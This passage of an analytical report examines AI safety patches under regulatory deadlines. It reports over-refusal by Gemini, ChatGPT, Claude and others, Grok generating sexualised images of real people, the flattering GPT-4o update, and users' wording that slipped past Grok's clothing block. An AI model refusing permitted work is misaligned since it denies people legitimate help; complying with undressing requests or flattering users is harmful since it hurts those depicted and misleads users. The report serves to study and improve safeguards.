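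The lower figure in the second round may reflect an improvement in Grok or just chance. If its true rate had stayed the same, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it didn't comply. In others it gave no answer, showed an error message or produced a picture of someone else, so some of these cases may have been malfunctions rather than safeguards working.

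ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or near-identical prompts that Reuters gave them, so blocking these requests was clearly possible. But Reuters didn't request any harmless edits for comparison, so its test doesn't show whether the models would have refused those too.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, Euronews) reports that AI Forensics also looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is harder to interpret than the Reuters result because xAI had marketed a "spicy mode" for adult content, and the report doesn't give the share of conversations that involved real people. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image the next day, it refused and described xAI's new blocks. One refusal and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards are both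 weak evidence.

The gaps remained in March. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, had taken xAI and X to court. On 9 March it used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Three days earlier, the companies' lawyers had written that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok permitted such imagery, and on 9 March they asked for details so that they could investigate.

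The companies said that they repeated the prompts and that the Grok feature inside X refused them. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), this didn't convince the judge because the companies had argued both that Grok couldn't produce sexual images of children and that nobody could guarantee this completely. They had also never tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because making such images is illegal. Any developer patching this kind of fault faces the same obstacle, since the most direct test of the patch may be a crime.

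### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, made the largest independent measurement of Grok's output on X. X had turned down their request for research data, so they used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image Grok had made. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

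An AI model first flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok appeared to have complied. To limit how many people had to look at disturbing material, one member of the team checked all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations searched. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may well have consented. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

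This 3% and the "about half" from New Year measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the patches removed nearly all the abuse. AI Forensics counted images by clothing, regardless of who was wearing it, while Fontana and colleagues counted sexualised edits of real people that a user had explicitly requested. The Delft sample also begins five weeks after the January changes and has no earlier period for comparison. It shows that the abuse continued on X after the patches, at low single-digit percentages on most days and slightly above 6% once, but not whether the patches reduced it.

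The 3% is a share of the images Grok made, not of the harmful requests it received, so it isn't a harmful compliance rate either. Grok would have complied with almost all of the harmful requests if users had made 1,600 of them, but with only about one in ten if they had made 15,000. The team couldn't retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would rise to about 5.8%.

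Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases asked for swimwear, the example X had given when it announced the clothing block. More asked Grok to make clothes more revealing (60.4%), swap them for a sexualised outfit (54.1%) or remove them (42.2%), and many conversations combined several of these requests. The block may have stopped requests for bikinis but missed other ways to get the same result. However, the share of swimwear requests before January, by the Delft team's definitions, is unknown.

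Many of the edits users asked Grok to make would look innocent out of context, such as undoing two shirt buttons, changing the material of a dress or turning someone to face another way. A filter based on wording alone would either miss much of the abuse or block legitimate requests, such as a shop asking to show a jacket unbuttoned. The team concluded that a safeguard has to consider the original picture, the request and the result together, which takes longer to build than a list of banned garments.

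But a much more selective fix might have been possible. The 1,526 cases in the study came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for 20.3% of the cases. Suspending those nine accounts would have stopped about 310 of the known cases without refusing anyone else's edits, at least until the nine users opened new accounts.

The study covered only public posts, not the app or website, where the other tests had found the larger gaps. Press reports suggest that the problem continued after the study. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated material on Grok, though the article, too, gives no rate.

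### Did Grok refuse harmless edits?

There is far less evidence about the opposite error, refusing acceptable requests. On 30 April, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported a wave of complaints on Reddit from people using Grok to edit pictures it had generated. They could still make new pictures, but Grok often blocked their edits with the message "Content Moderated". Some said this happened with fully clothed characters and minor edits. One user was trying to keep a character's appearance consistent between scenes, and another could add clothes to a figure but not remove them afterwards.

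If the complaints were accurate, many of these refusals were clear over-refusals, since the characters weren't real people and the edits weren't sexual. The case of the user who couldn't remove the added clothes is less clear. According to an update on 1 May, sexual edits were working again in Grok's "Imagine" tab, but edits through chat still sometimes triggered the filter.

Many users assumed that xAI had quietly tightened its rules. This was reasonable because the company had removed an adult-content setting the month before, and mistaken warnings about child abuse material had locked some people out of their accounts. Others blamed a fault in a new test feature. One user posted a supposed reply from support staff saying that the team knew of the problem and expected to fix it soon, though PiunikaWeb doubted it was real. Still, a fault would explain why new pictures went through while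 trivial edits failed, and why the blocks eased within about a day.

Like the complaints about Codex, these suggest that some harmless requests failed, but they don't show how common this was. They are even weaker evidence about January, when the official deadlines were closest together. Reuters, AI Forensics, Offlimits and the Delft team all searched for harmful pictures in the first three months, and none of them tested whether Grok would still make harmless edits, such as removing a stain from a shirt.

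### How much did the deadlines cause?

Judging by the dates, the deadlines appear to have driven the patches. Four deadlines fell between 2 and 21 January: India's original deadline, its extension, Ofcom's deadline, and California's five-day deadline for xAI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*. The companies made four known changes in the same period, and three of them, on about 4, 9 and 20 January, came on the day of a deadline or the day before.

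However, due dates and the days before them made up 8 of those 20 days. If the four changes had fallen on random days, three or more would have landed on those eight days about 18% of the time. xAI also gave only an approximate date for its last change. The remaining change, the clothing block of 14 January, did not fall on a due date or the day before one. It came on the day California opened its investigation and a few days after two countries had blocked Grok altogether.

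Other pressures were at least as strong as the deadlines. Keir Starmer, the UK prime minister, was open to banning X, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores. A ban or removal would have hurt the company more than a late reply to a regulator. Newspapers were also publishing new examples every day. The paywall might have appeared on 9 January even if Ofcom had set no deadline.

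The scope of the laws may have influenced which versions of Grok were patched. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could investigate X because people share content there, but warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. The changes of 9 and 14 January applied to Grok on X but not to its app and website. The laws can't be the whole explanation, since India's letter mentioned "xAI's other services" and California wrote to xAI itself. Another possible reason is that the pictures on X were the ones everybody could see.

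Haste is a plausible reason for the crude patches of early January, but less so by March, when xAI had had time to build something better. The Offlimits test came 54 days after X announced the clothing block. Anthropic took 18 days in June to replace the classifier that had led to Fable 5's suspension, and three of Grok's competitors were already refusing the Reuters prompts in January.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards on purpose to attract users, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX, says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused Grok. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the harmful pictures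 resulted from a business decision, and a longer deadline wouldn't have prevented them.

The Dutch ruling put more direct pressure on xAI over Grok's behaviour than any of the January deadlines. The judge banned xAI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of violation, up to €10 million. The companies also had ten working days after receiving the judgment to confirm in writing how they had complied, according to Jahangir (2026), *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

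This is close to the situation in which the cost rule predicts over-refusal. A single missed picture could be expensive for xAI, the order set no penalty for wrongful refusals, and Grok can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented. The safest response would be to refuse all such edits, including those from people altering pictures of themselves. Complaints about blocked edits came five weeks after the ruling, but no published source links them to it. They were also about invented characters, whom the consent rule doesn't cover.

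Better evidence may exist inside the companies. The European Commission's order of 8 January requires X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October, when it narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Internal messages from the week of 9 January could show whether staff had a more precise filter in mind and chose the paywall because they had run out of time.

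## Do models over-refuse when no deadline applies?

Models over-refuse even when no deadline applies. Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions in XSTest when no regulator was waiting for a fix, and users of Gemini and ChatGPT complained about similar refusals in 2025 and 2026. If refusals rise after a legal deadline, the deadline may not be the cause. It is a cause only if refusals rise more than they would have without it.

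Changes that no deadline could have influenced are hard to find. The table lists four changes to deployed products, each with the nearest legal date.

| Change | When | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT sends sensitive conversations to another model** | September 2025 | None known |
| **Google AI Studio starts erasing whole answers** | About 11 March 2026 | India's synthetic media rules, in force since 20 February |
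| **Gemini app update** | About 26 August 2026 | EU ban on AI sexual images, from 2 December |
| **ChatGPT limits on weapons and past attacks** | 30 October 2026 | New York's chatbot law and ChatGPT's new EU duties, both January 2027 |

There is no public evidence that any of these laws required the change beside it. India's rules, for example, cover synthetic media, while the AI Studio complaints were mostly about text. But companies prepare for laws in advance and rarely explain why they changed a filter, so these cases are only a rough comparison.

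Some cases that look free of deadlines are weaker evidence. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained in July that Claude often suspected a nefarious purpose behind harmless questions. Shortly before that, Anthropic had put a new classifier around Fable 5 in the wake of US export controls. The classifier may not have affected Grush's experience, but the case can't show what happens without government pressure.

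### Gemini's filters

In March 2026, users of AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try its models, noticed that a filter had begun to erase whole answers. Previously it had stopped answers partway and left the text already written on the screen. The forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* contains many examples of harmless text that the filter blocked, including a scene of a baby eating ice cream and another of a waiter recommending wine to two adults.

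Users who wrote in Persian or Russian reported that the same requests worked in English. Another user found that the Gemini app accepted text that AI Studio blocked. Both comparisons suggest that an added filter, not the model, blocked the requests. The filter may have worked worse in some languages.

One user estimated that at least 70% of the blocks were mistakes, though this isn't the share of harmless requests that were blocked. The user's more useful observation was that a blocked answer almost always got through on the second or third attempt. The request hadn't changed, so the filter was probably reacting to small differences between the answers, as it would if many harmless answers scored close to the threshold.

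Over-refusal is less noticeable when users can retry. If a harmless answer has a one in three chance of being blocked on each try, only one request in 27 is blocked three times in a row. But users complained that each erased answer still counted against their daily quota.

Google's reasons are unknown. According to users, the head of AI Studio asked for examples and then stopped replying. One user suspected a coding accident. Another argued that a company like Google would always rather block too much than too little. A company can have that preference even without the threat of a fine, because a harmful answer that gets through can also lead to embarrassing headlines.

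The evidence about the August update to the Gemini app is thinner. It comes mainly from The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an anonymous account of complaints on Google's forums and elsewhere. Users said the new version refused fiction mentioning blood or injury. One reported that it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's Google Play rating reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. That is a large drop, but ratings reflect everything in an update, and angry users are more likely to leave them.

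The same account describes 26 tests by a forum user, who found that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions but still produced explicit anime-style pictures. If so, the filter was over-blocking and under-blocking at the same time. But the account gives two dates for these tests: 9 August, which is before the update, and 9 September, which is a day after the account was published. The tests therefore can't show what the update changed. An older thread, *Urgent Concern Regarding NSFW Image Generation and User Safety in Gemini*, already contained complaints about inappropriate pictures, so the update may have left an existing gap open.

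Over-refusal can also come from an update that nobody presented as a safety patch. In May 2025, Google began sending requests for one preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version. Techzine reported that an app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse became unusable, without any change by its developer, because it began telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process.

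### ChatGPT's rerouted conversations

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different one. OpenAI said this would give more helpful answers because reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently. A week earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company. The press report *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* mentions several such wrongful-death lawsuits and OpenAI's denial of the allegations in the Raine case.

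Rerouting a conversation still gives the user an answer, so it isn't a refusal. But users also complained about interruptions and refusals that autumn. A parent on OpenAI's user forum had written fan fiction with ChatGPT without trouble in August, but later reported being interrupted after trying to describe a hug between two characters. In another thread, *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a user described a refusal over characters holding hands. Neither user could tell whether the rerouting, a filter or the model's own training was responsible.

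OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged part of the problem in October. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to be careful about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI planned to relax the restrictions. His statement is better evidence than the forum posts because he had little reason to exaggerate the fault, but it does not include a rate of over-refusal.

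No known law set a date for the rerouting, but OpenAI had given itself 120 days for a wider set of safety changes and was facing lawsuits and bad publicity. Staff can rush to meet a date that their own company has announced, just as Anthropic hurried the launch safeguards for Fable 5. The case shows that over-refusal can happen without a legal deadline, but it doesn't rule out haste as a cause.

The pressure continued after the first changes. Curry (2025) reported in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that in December OpenAI introduced new rules for users under 18 with its GPT-5.2 model.

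### Restrictions that OpenAI chose

OpenAI sometimes chooses to have ChatGPT refuse harmless questions. On 30 October, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT won't explain which weapons an attacker used or how they got them, even if the facts are easy to find elsewhere. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected a community, or how to recognise warning signs.

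ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question "appears harmless", a phrase Chen (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Adds Stricter Limits For Teens Asking About Firearms*. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions that could enable violence, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), so the new limits mostly affect questions that the old rules allowed.

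A company might knowingly refuse a historian because somebody planning an attack can send the same question, so OpenAI has to answer both people or neither. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask how an attacker got a gun is planning an attack. By the cost rule, OpenAI should refuse them all if helping the planner is more than 99,999 times as bad as refusing one of the others. A company could reasonably decide that it is when the possible harm is a mass killing.

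Both the historian and the planner can find the facts in a library, so a refusal harms the historian less but also does less to stop the planner.

Refusing the historian's harmless question is over-refusal, but the system is doing what OpenAI intended, not misclassifying the question. More time to build it would only make the refusals more reliable. A researcher who compared ChatGPT before and after the change would see over-refusal rise and might wrongly blame haste. To avoid this, the researcher could score harmless questions that OpenAI's policy forbids ChatGPT to answer separately from those it allows. If ChatGPT also stopped answering questions about how a town recovered from a shooting, that would be a mistake by OpenAI's own standard.

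ChatGPT can also misapply its teen limits, because it estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 2% of the 900 adults for teenagers. The restricted group then contains 90 teenagers and 18 adults, so one in six of its members is an adult. Adults can correct the error by confirming their age through a verification company.

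### Criticism of political leaders

The best measurements of refusals without a known deadline concern political criticism and come from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded through a trust that Meta paid into. In March 2026, it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets, such as the leader by name and the government as a whole. It sent each model seven kinds of request about each target, five times each. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet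 address, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off.

Two of the seven requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these for the five permissive places and 34% for the five restrictive ones. They refused requests for an opinion equally often for both groups (41%), and nearly always refused to justify or satirise violence. Only some models showed the gap for critical material.

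| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 16% | 59% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 7% | 35% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 4% | 30% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 1% | 30% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 30% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 23% | 24% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0% | 0% |
| **Grok 4 Fast** | 0% | 0% |

The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, after adjusting for differences between models, places and targets. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, probably because the study covered only ten places.

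Some of these refusals may be more defensible than the Board suggests. It warns that the models might refuse to help protesters in Brisbane, where criticising a foreign king is legal. But the flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, and somebody handing out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison, which gives a model some reason for caution. The limerick request didn't mention a protest, so it is a fairer test of over-refusal. Most models refused it less often than the flyer.

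Do the refusals come from legal pressure or from training data? The Board measured only the models' answers and acknowledges that it can't determine the cause. Its results do count against some simple explanations. Google made both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so pressure on the company can't by itself explain why only one of them refused. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdogan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. (The Board's figures on Taiwan for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models contradict its text, apparently because somebody mixed up the row labels.)

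The models' own explanations are weak evidence of why they refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed one refusal to a rule against flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, but it could have learned to associate that law with refusal by training on ordinary text about Thailand, without any instruction from a government or Google.

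A separate study, published in *Nature* in May, supports the idea that governments can influence models through training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it answered that China generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese it said this depends on the definition. The researchers reported no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots' answers, but censorship of newspapers and websites could still affect a model that later learns from them.

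DeepSeek's models are the most likely to reflect legal pressure, because Chinese rules require providers to correct prohibited output "promptly". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a clear opinion about China's authorities 60 times, and every one was favourable. But training on Chinese text or a decision by the company could have produced the same result.

### What would isolate the effect of a deadline?

Publicity, lawsuits, cautious training and deliberate policy can all cause over-refusal, and a deadline often coincides with some of them. The Grok deadlines, for example, came during a scandal. A fair comparison therefore needs two groups of developers who face the same fault, publicity and penalty but have different amounts of time to respond.

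One approach is to compare places. If two countries passed the same rule but gave companies different amounts of time to comply, researchers could put the same harmless questions to a product in both, before and after the change:

effect of less time = (rise in over-refusal with the short deadline) − (rise with the long deadline)

New York's chatbot law won't provide this test by itself, because comparing New York with a state that has no such law would measure the effect of the whole law, including its ban on features that may be harmless. The comparison would also fail if a company shipped one patch everywhere, since both states would get the rushed version.

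A laboratory experiment would more cleanly separate the effect of time from the effect of the penalty for harmful answers. Researchers could give 40 teams copies of the same faulty model, then randomly assign each team either two days or two months to patch it and either a large or a small penalty. Each patch would need a large paired test set, because over-refusal is rare in good models. Using a standard formula for independent samples, the researchers would need about 4,700 harmless questions per patch for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 0.5% to 1% between two patches.

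Measuring both errors would also show whether a patch had mainly lowered the filter's threshold or made it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. In the two-curve model, its separation is about 3.6. If a patch raises over-refusal to 5% but cuts misses to 2%, the separation is about 3.7, so the team has mainly lowered the threshold, as a large penalty would encourage. If over-refusal rises to 5% and misses stay at 10%, the separation falls to 2.9, so the filter has become worse at telling the requests apart, as the theory predicts when a team runs out of time.

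## Which patching practices hold up when time is short?

No experiment has yet compared how well teams patch the same AI model under short and long deadlines. However, software engineers have measured how often ordinary software fixes fail, and several of their precautions also suit safety patches. AI companies have used some of these precautions in emergencies. For a patch made under a fixed legal deadline, though, no company seems to have published both the share of harmful requests the model still answered and the share of harmless requests it refused.

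### How software fixes fail

Fixes to widely used software go wrong fairly often. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied fixes for more than 3,000 security holes in 682 open-source projects. They searched for holes that developers had returned to after the first fix and read 50 of these cases closely. From that sample, they estimated that about 7% of security fixes left part of the hole open and about 5% broke something else. Both figures are probably too low, because the search found only later changes that mentioned the original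 hole or fix.

In software, an incomplete fix is roughly equivalent to harmful compliance, and a fix that breaks something is closer to over-refusal. Developers in the sample typically took six months to finish an incomplete fix but only one month to repair one that broke something. Users probably complain sooner about a broken program than about a remaining flaw they can't see. Over-refusal may last longer than other breakage because users often can't tell that a refusal is a fault.

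Neither study compared hurried fixes with unhurried ones. In Li and Paxson's data, developers had finished 78.8% of the fixes by the time each vulnerability became public, so most of them probably weren't rushing to beat attackers. The studies' percentages show that fixes often fail even without a deadline, but they don't apply to AI models.

The causes of failure carry over better to AI models. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) lists three causes of incomplete fixes: developers are misled by a crash's symptoms, overlook similar parts of the program, or introduce a new error. Microsoft's list of banned phrases for Copilot treated a symptom, and X's clothing block covered the Grok account on X but not Grok's own app.

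### The danger of an untested fast route

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small file to help detect new kinds of attack. More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update was routine, so neither an emergency nor a deadline explains the failure.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. New versions of the program went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection files went out by a faster route without these stages. An automatic checker was supposed to catch faulty files, but it had a bug, and staff trusted it partly because earlier files had worked.

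CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received the file but didn't help those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again as of 29 July, ten days later. The company has since added release stages and checks to the fast route, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

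AI developers have a similar fast route for changing word lists, thresholds and system prompts, and may be tempted to skip the tests they would run on a new model. Even China's two-sided refusal test arguably doesn't cover the addition of a keyword. Developers should still run a short version of their usual tests on quick changes.

AI developers can undo a faulty patch more easily than CrowdStrike could, because a chatbot's filter normally runs on the developer's own servers and removing it restores the service for everyone. But a filter that makes a chatbot refuse one harmless question in a hundred may go unnoticed, unlike an update that crashes eight million computers.

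### Temporary blocks that expire

A developer can stop a newly discovered fault with a narrow block and replace it later with a durable fix, such as a trained classifier. The block should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Writing a block takes a few hours, and adding the date takes minutes. China's 2023 draft rules followed a similar sequence, with filtering first and retraining within three months.

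The expiry date matters because wrongful refusals add up. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day. A crude filter that wrongly blocks 5% of them refuses 150,000 over three days, while a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1% refuses 365,000 if it stays for a year.

No published study compares blocks that expire with blocks that don't, so the evidence for expiry dates is indirect. ChatGPT's name filter was still running about 20 months after the dispute that probably led to it, and an expiry date would have made someone reconsider it. Anthropic replaced its broadest biology filter after two months, apparently without needing one.

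Letting a temporary block expire automatically is dangerous if the durable fix is late. A block on instructions for a nerve agent should stay on until a named person decides to remove it, and the expiry date should serve only as the deadline for that decision. It is safer to let a block on a chatbot's rude jokes expire than to risk forgetting to remove it.

### A test set that exists before the incident

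A paired test set can expose a bad patch within hours, but a developer with a 72-hour deadline has little time to write the test set, so its minimum size matters.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and a patch might raise this to 1%. The developer sends a separate sample of harmless prompts to each version, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A standard formula gives the number of prompts per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

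n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025

≈ 4,700

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. On average, the old version would refuse about 24 of its 4,700 prompts and the new one about 47. With 300 prompts, the averages would be 1.5 and 3, too close to tell apart reliably.

Large increases are much easier to detect.

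| Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Harmless prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 860 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

The test set can include fewer harmful prompts than benign ones because error rates on harmful prompts are usually higher. Detecting a fall in harmful compliance from 5% to 2% takes about 580 harmful prompts per version.

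Sending the same prompts to both versions also saves work, because the developer only has to count the results that changed. If the patch adds refusals without removing any, about 1,600 harmless prompts are enough to detect a rise from 0.5% to 1%. That many prompts would produce eight new refusals on average, and six would be statistically significant if none were removed. In practice, a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some results would change by chance and the developer would need more prompts.

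Generating the test's two sets of 4,700 answers takes about 16 minutes, at ten seconds per answer and 100 answers at a time. A person could then read the 70 or so refusals in under two and a half hours.

Assembling the prompts takes the most time. At two minutes each, writing and checking 4,700 prompts takes 157 hours, or about four working weeks for one person. Seven people could just about finish in three days, but they would have no time left for the patch. A language model can write prompts faster, but its prompts may not resemble what people ask. To estimate how many users a patch will affect, a developer needs prompts that reflect real traffic, including routine requests.

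A general test set also can't anticipate every fault. Staff would still have to write some harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones on the day, and keep them separate from any they use as training data. Using a ready-made set is plausible because the arithmetic is sound and earlier experiments show that tests on harmless requests reveal over-refusal, but no company has published a case in which such a set caught a bad patch before a legal deadline.

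### Trying a filter silently

In a silent trial, a new filter scores live requests without blocking them, and staff compare its decisions with the current system's. Staff don't have to find representative prompts, because real users supply them.

Anthropic ran its 2026 classifiers in a silent trial for a month before publishing refusal rates. Uber also uses silent trials for the filters around its customer-facing AI assistants (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, *Persona Guardrail*, 2026). Each filter works from a written list of what the assistant is for, and the trial reveals legitimate uses that can be added to the list.

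In a test on one representative assistant, the model that Uber chose for its filters approved 99% to 100% of three sets of harmless queries meant to reflect real traffic, but also 15% of adversarial queries. A separate benchmark used 2,180 labelled messages, most of them synthetic. One round of reading the filter's mistakes and revising its rules cut the share of unwanted messages it let through from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrongful blocks stayed at about 3.7%. Adding a list of forbidden requests then raised wrongful blocks to 8.2% and made the filter slightly less accurate overall. A hurried team may therefore make its filter worse by adding every rule it can think of.

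When the old and new filters disagree, the new one may be right, so people have to read a sample of the disagreements. Suppose the new filter would have blocked 2,000 of a million requests that the old one allowed. If staff read 200 of these at random and find 180 harmless, the new filter would wrongly block about 1,800 of the million. At two minutes per request, reading the sample takes less than seven hours.

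This method reveals little about harmful requests that both filters miss, since neither flags them for staff to read. The harmful half of a paired test set has to include such requests. A silent trial also leaves users exposed to the fault, so a developer with a serious problem should keep a temporary block on while testing its replacement. Setting up the trial might take a few hours if the product already supports it, and collecting requests takes at least a day, because people ask different things at work and in the evening.

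### Releasing a patch to a few users first

Developers can release a patch to 1% of users, watch for problems, and then extend it in steps. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the same computers and stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

Small increases in over-refusal are much harder to detect than crashes. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and one in 100 is a harmless question on the patch's subject. Releasing the patch to 1% of traffic then yields 100 relevant questions a day, so collecting 4,700 takes 47 days. A service with 100 million requests a day would need less than half a day. Gradual release is therefore much more useful to the largest companies for detecting subtle errors quickly.

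A company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company trusted the positive results and launched the update. People tend to rate flattery highly, so ratings were a poor way to detect it. Ratings should work better for detecting refusals, because refusals annoy people, but a refusal that affects one user in 1,000 would barely change the average.

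Rolling out a patch in stages takes at least several hours and usually days. Users still waiting for it remain exposed to the original fault, which a regulator may not accept. The developer can avoid this by first blocking the fault for everyone, then gradually replacing the block with a better fix.

### Rolling back

Rollback has the best record in real emergencies, though not under legal deadlines. After changing the system prompt late at night, OpenAI began rolling back the flattering update three days after finishing its release. Staff spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

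OpenAI first made a quick partial fix for the model's flattery, then a more complete one. A precise repair was difficult because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspected that the combination had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check, but it couldn't confirm this and retrain the model over a weekend. It could restore the previous version without an exact diagnosis.

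OpenAI later promised to add the missing test for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user ratings look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

Rolling back a safety patch to stop it from blocking harmless requests also removes its protection. If a filter blocks harmless questions about chemistry, removing it lets the dangerous ones through again. Developers can limit this problem by giving each filter its own off switch, but they have to do this before an emergency.

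### Filters that read a written policy

Training a classifier usually means collecting thousands of labelled examples. Developers can instead use a model that reads a written policy each time it judges a request. They can then change the filter just by editing the policy.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models released by OpenAI. The developer supplies a policy and the text to be judged, and the model gives a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company often launches a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Small classifiers first pick out the content that needs a closer look, which saves computing power. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

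Staff can also write policies before they need them. OpenAI has published policies on teenagers' safety that developers can give directly to a model. They cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent role-play.

The 2025 models were modestly accurate. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one scored 46.3% on an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The report gives only a combined score on two simpler tests, so readers can't work out the two error rates. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In a newer test, *SafePyramid* (2026), the gpt-oss-safeguard models did much worse than GPT-5.5 at finding every rule that a text violated.

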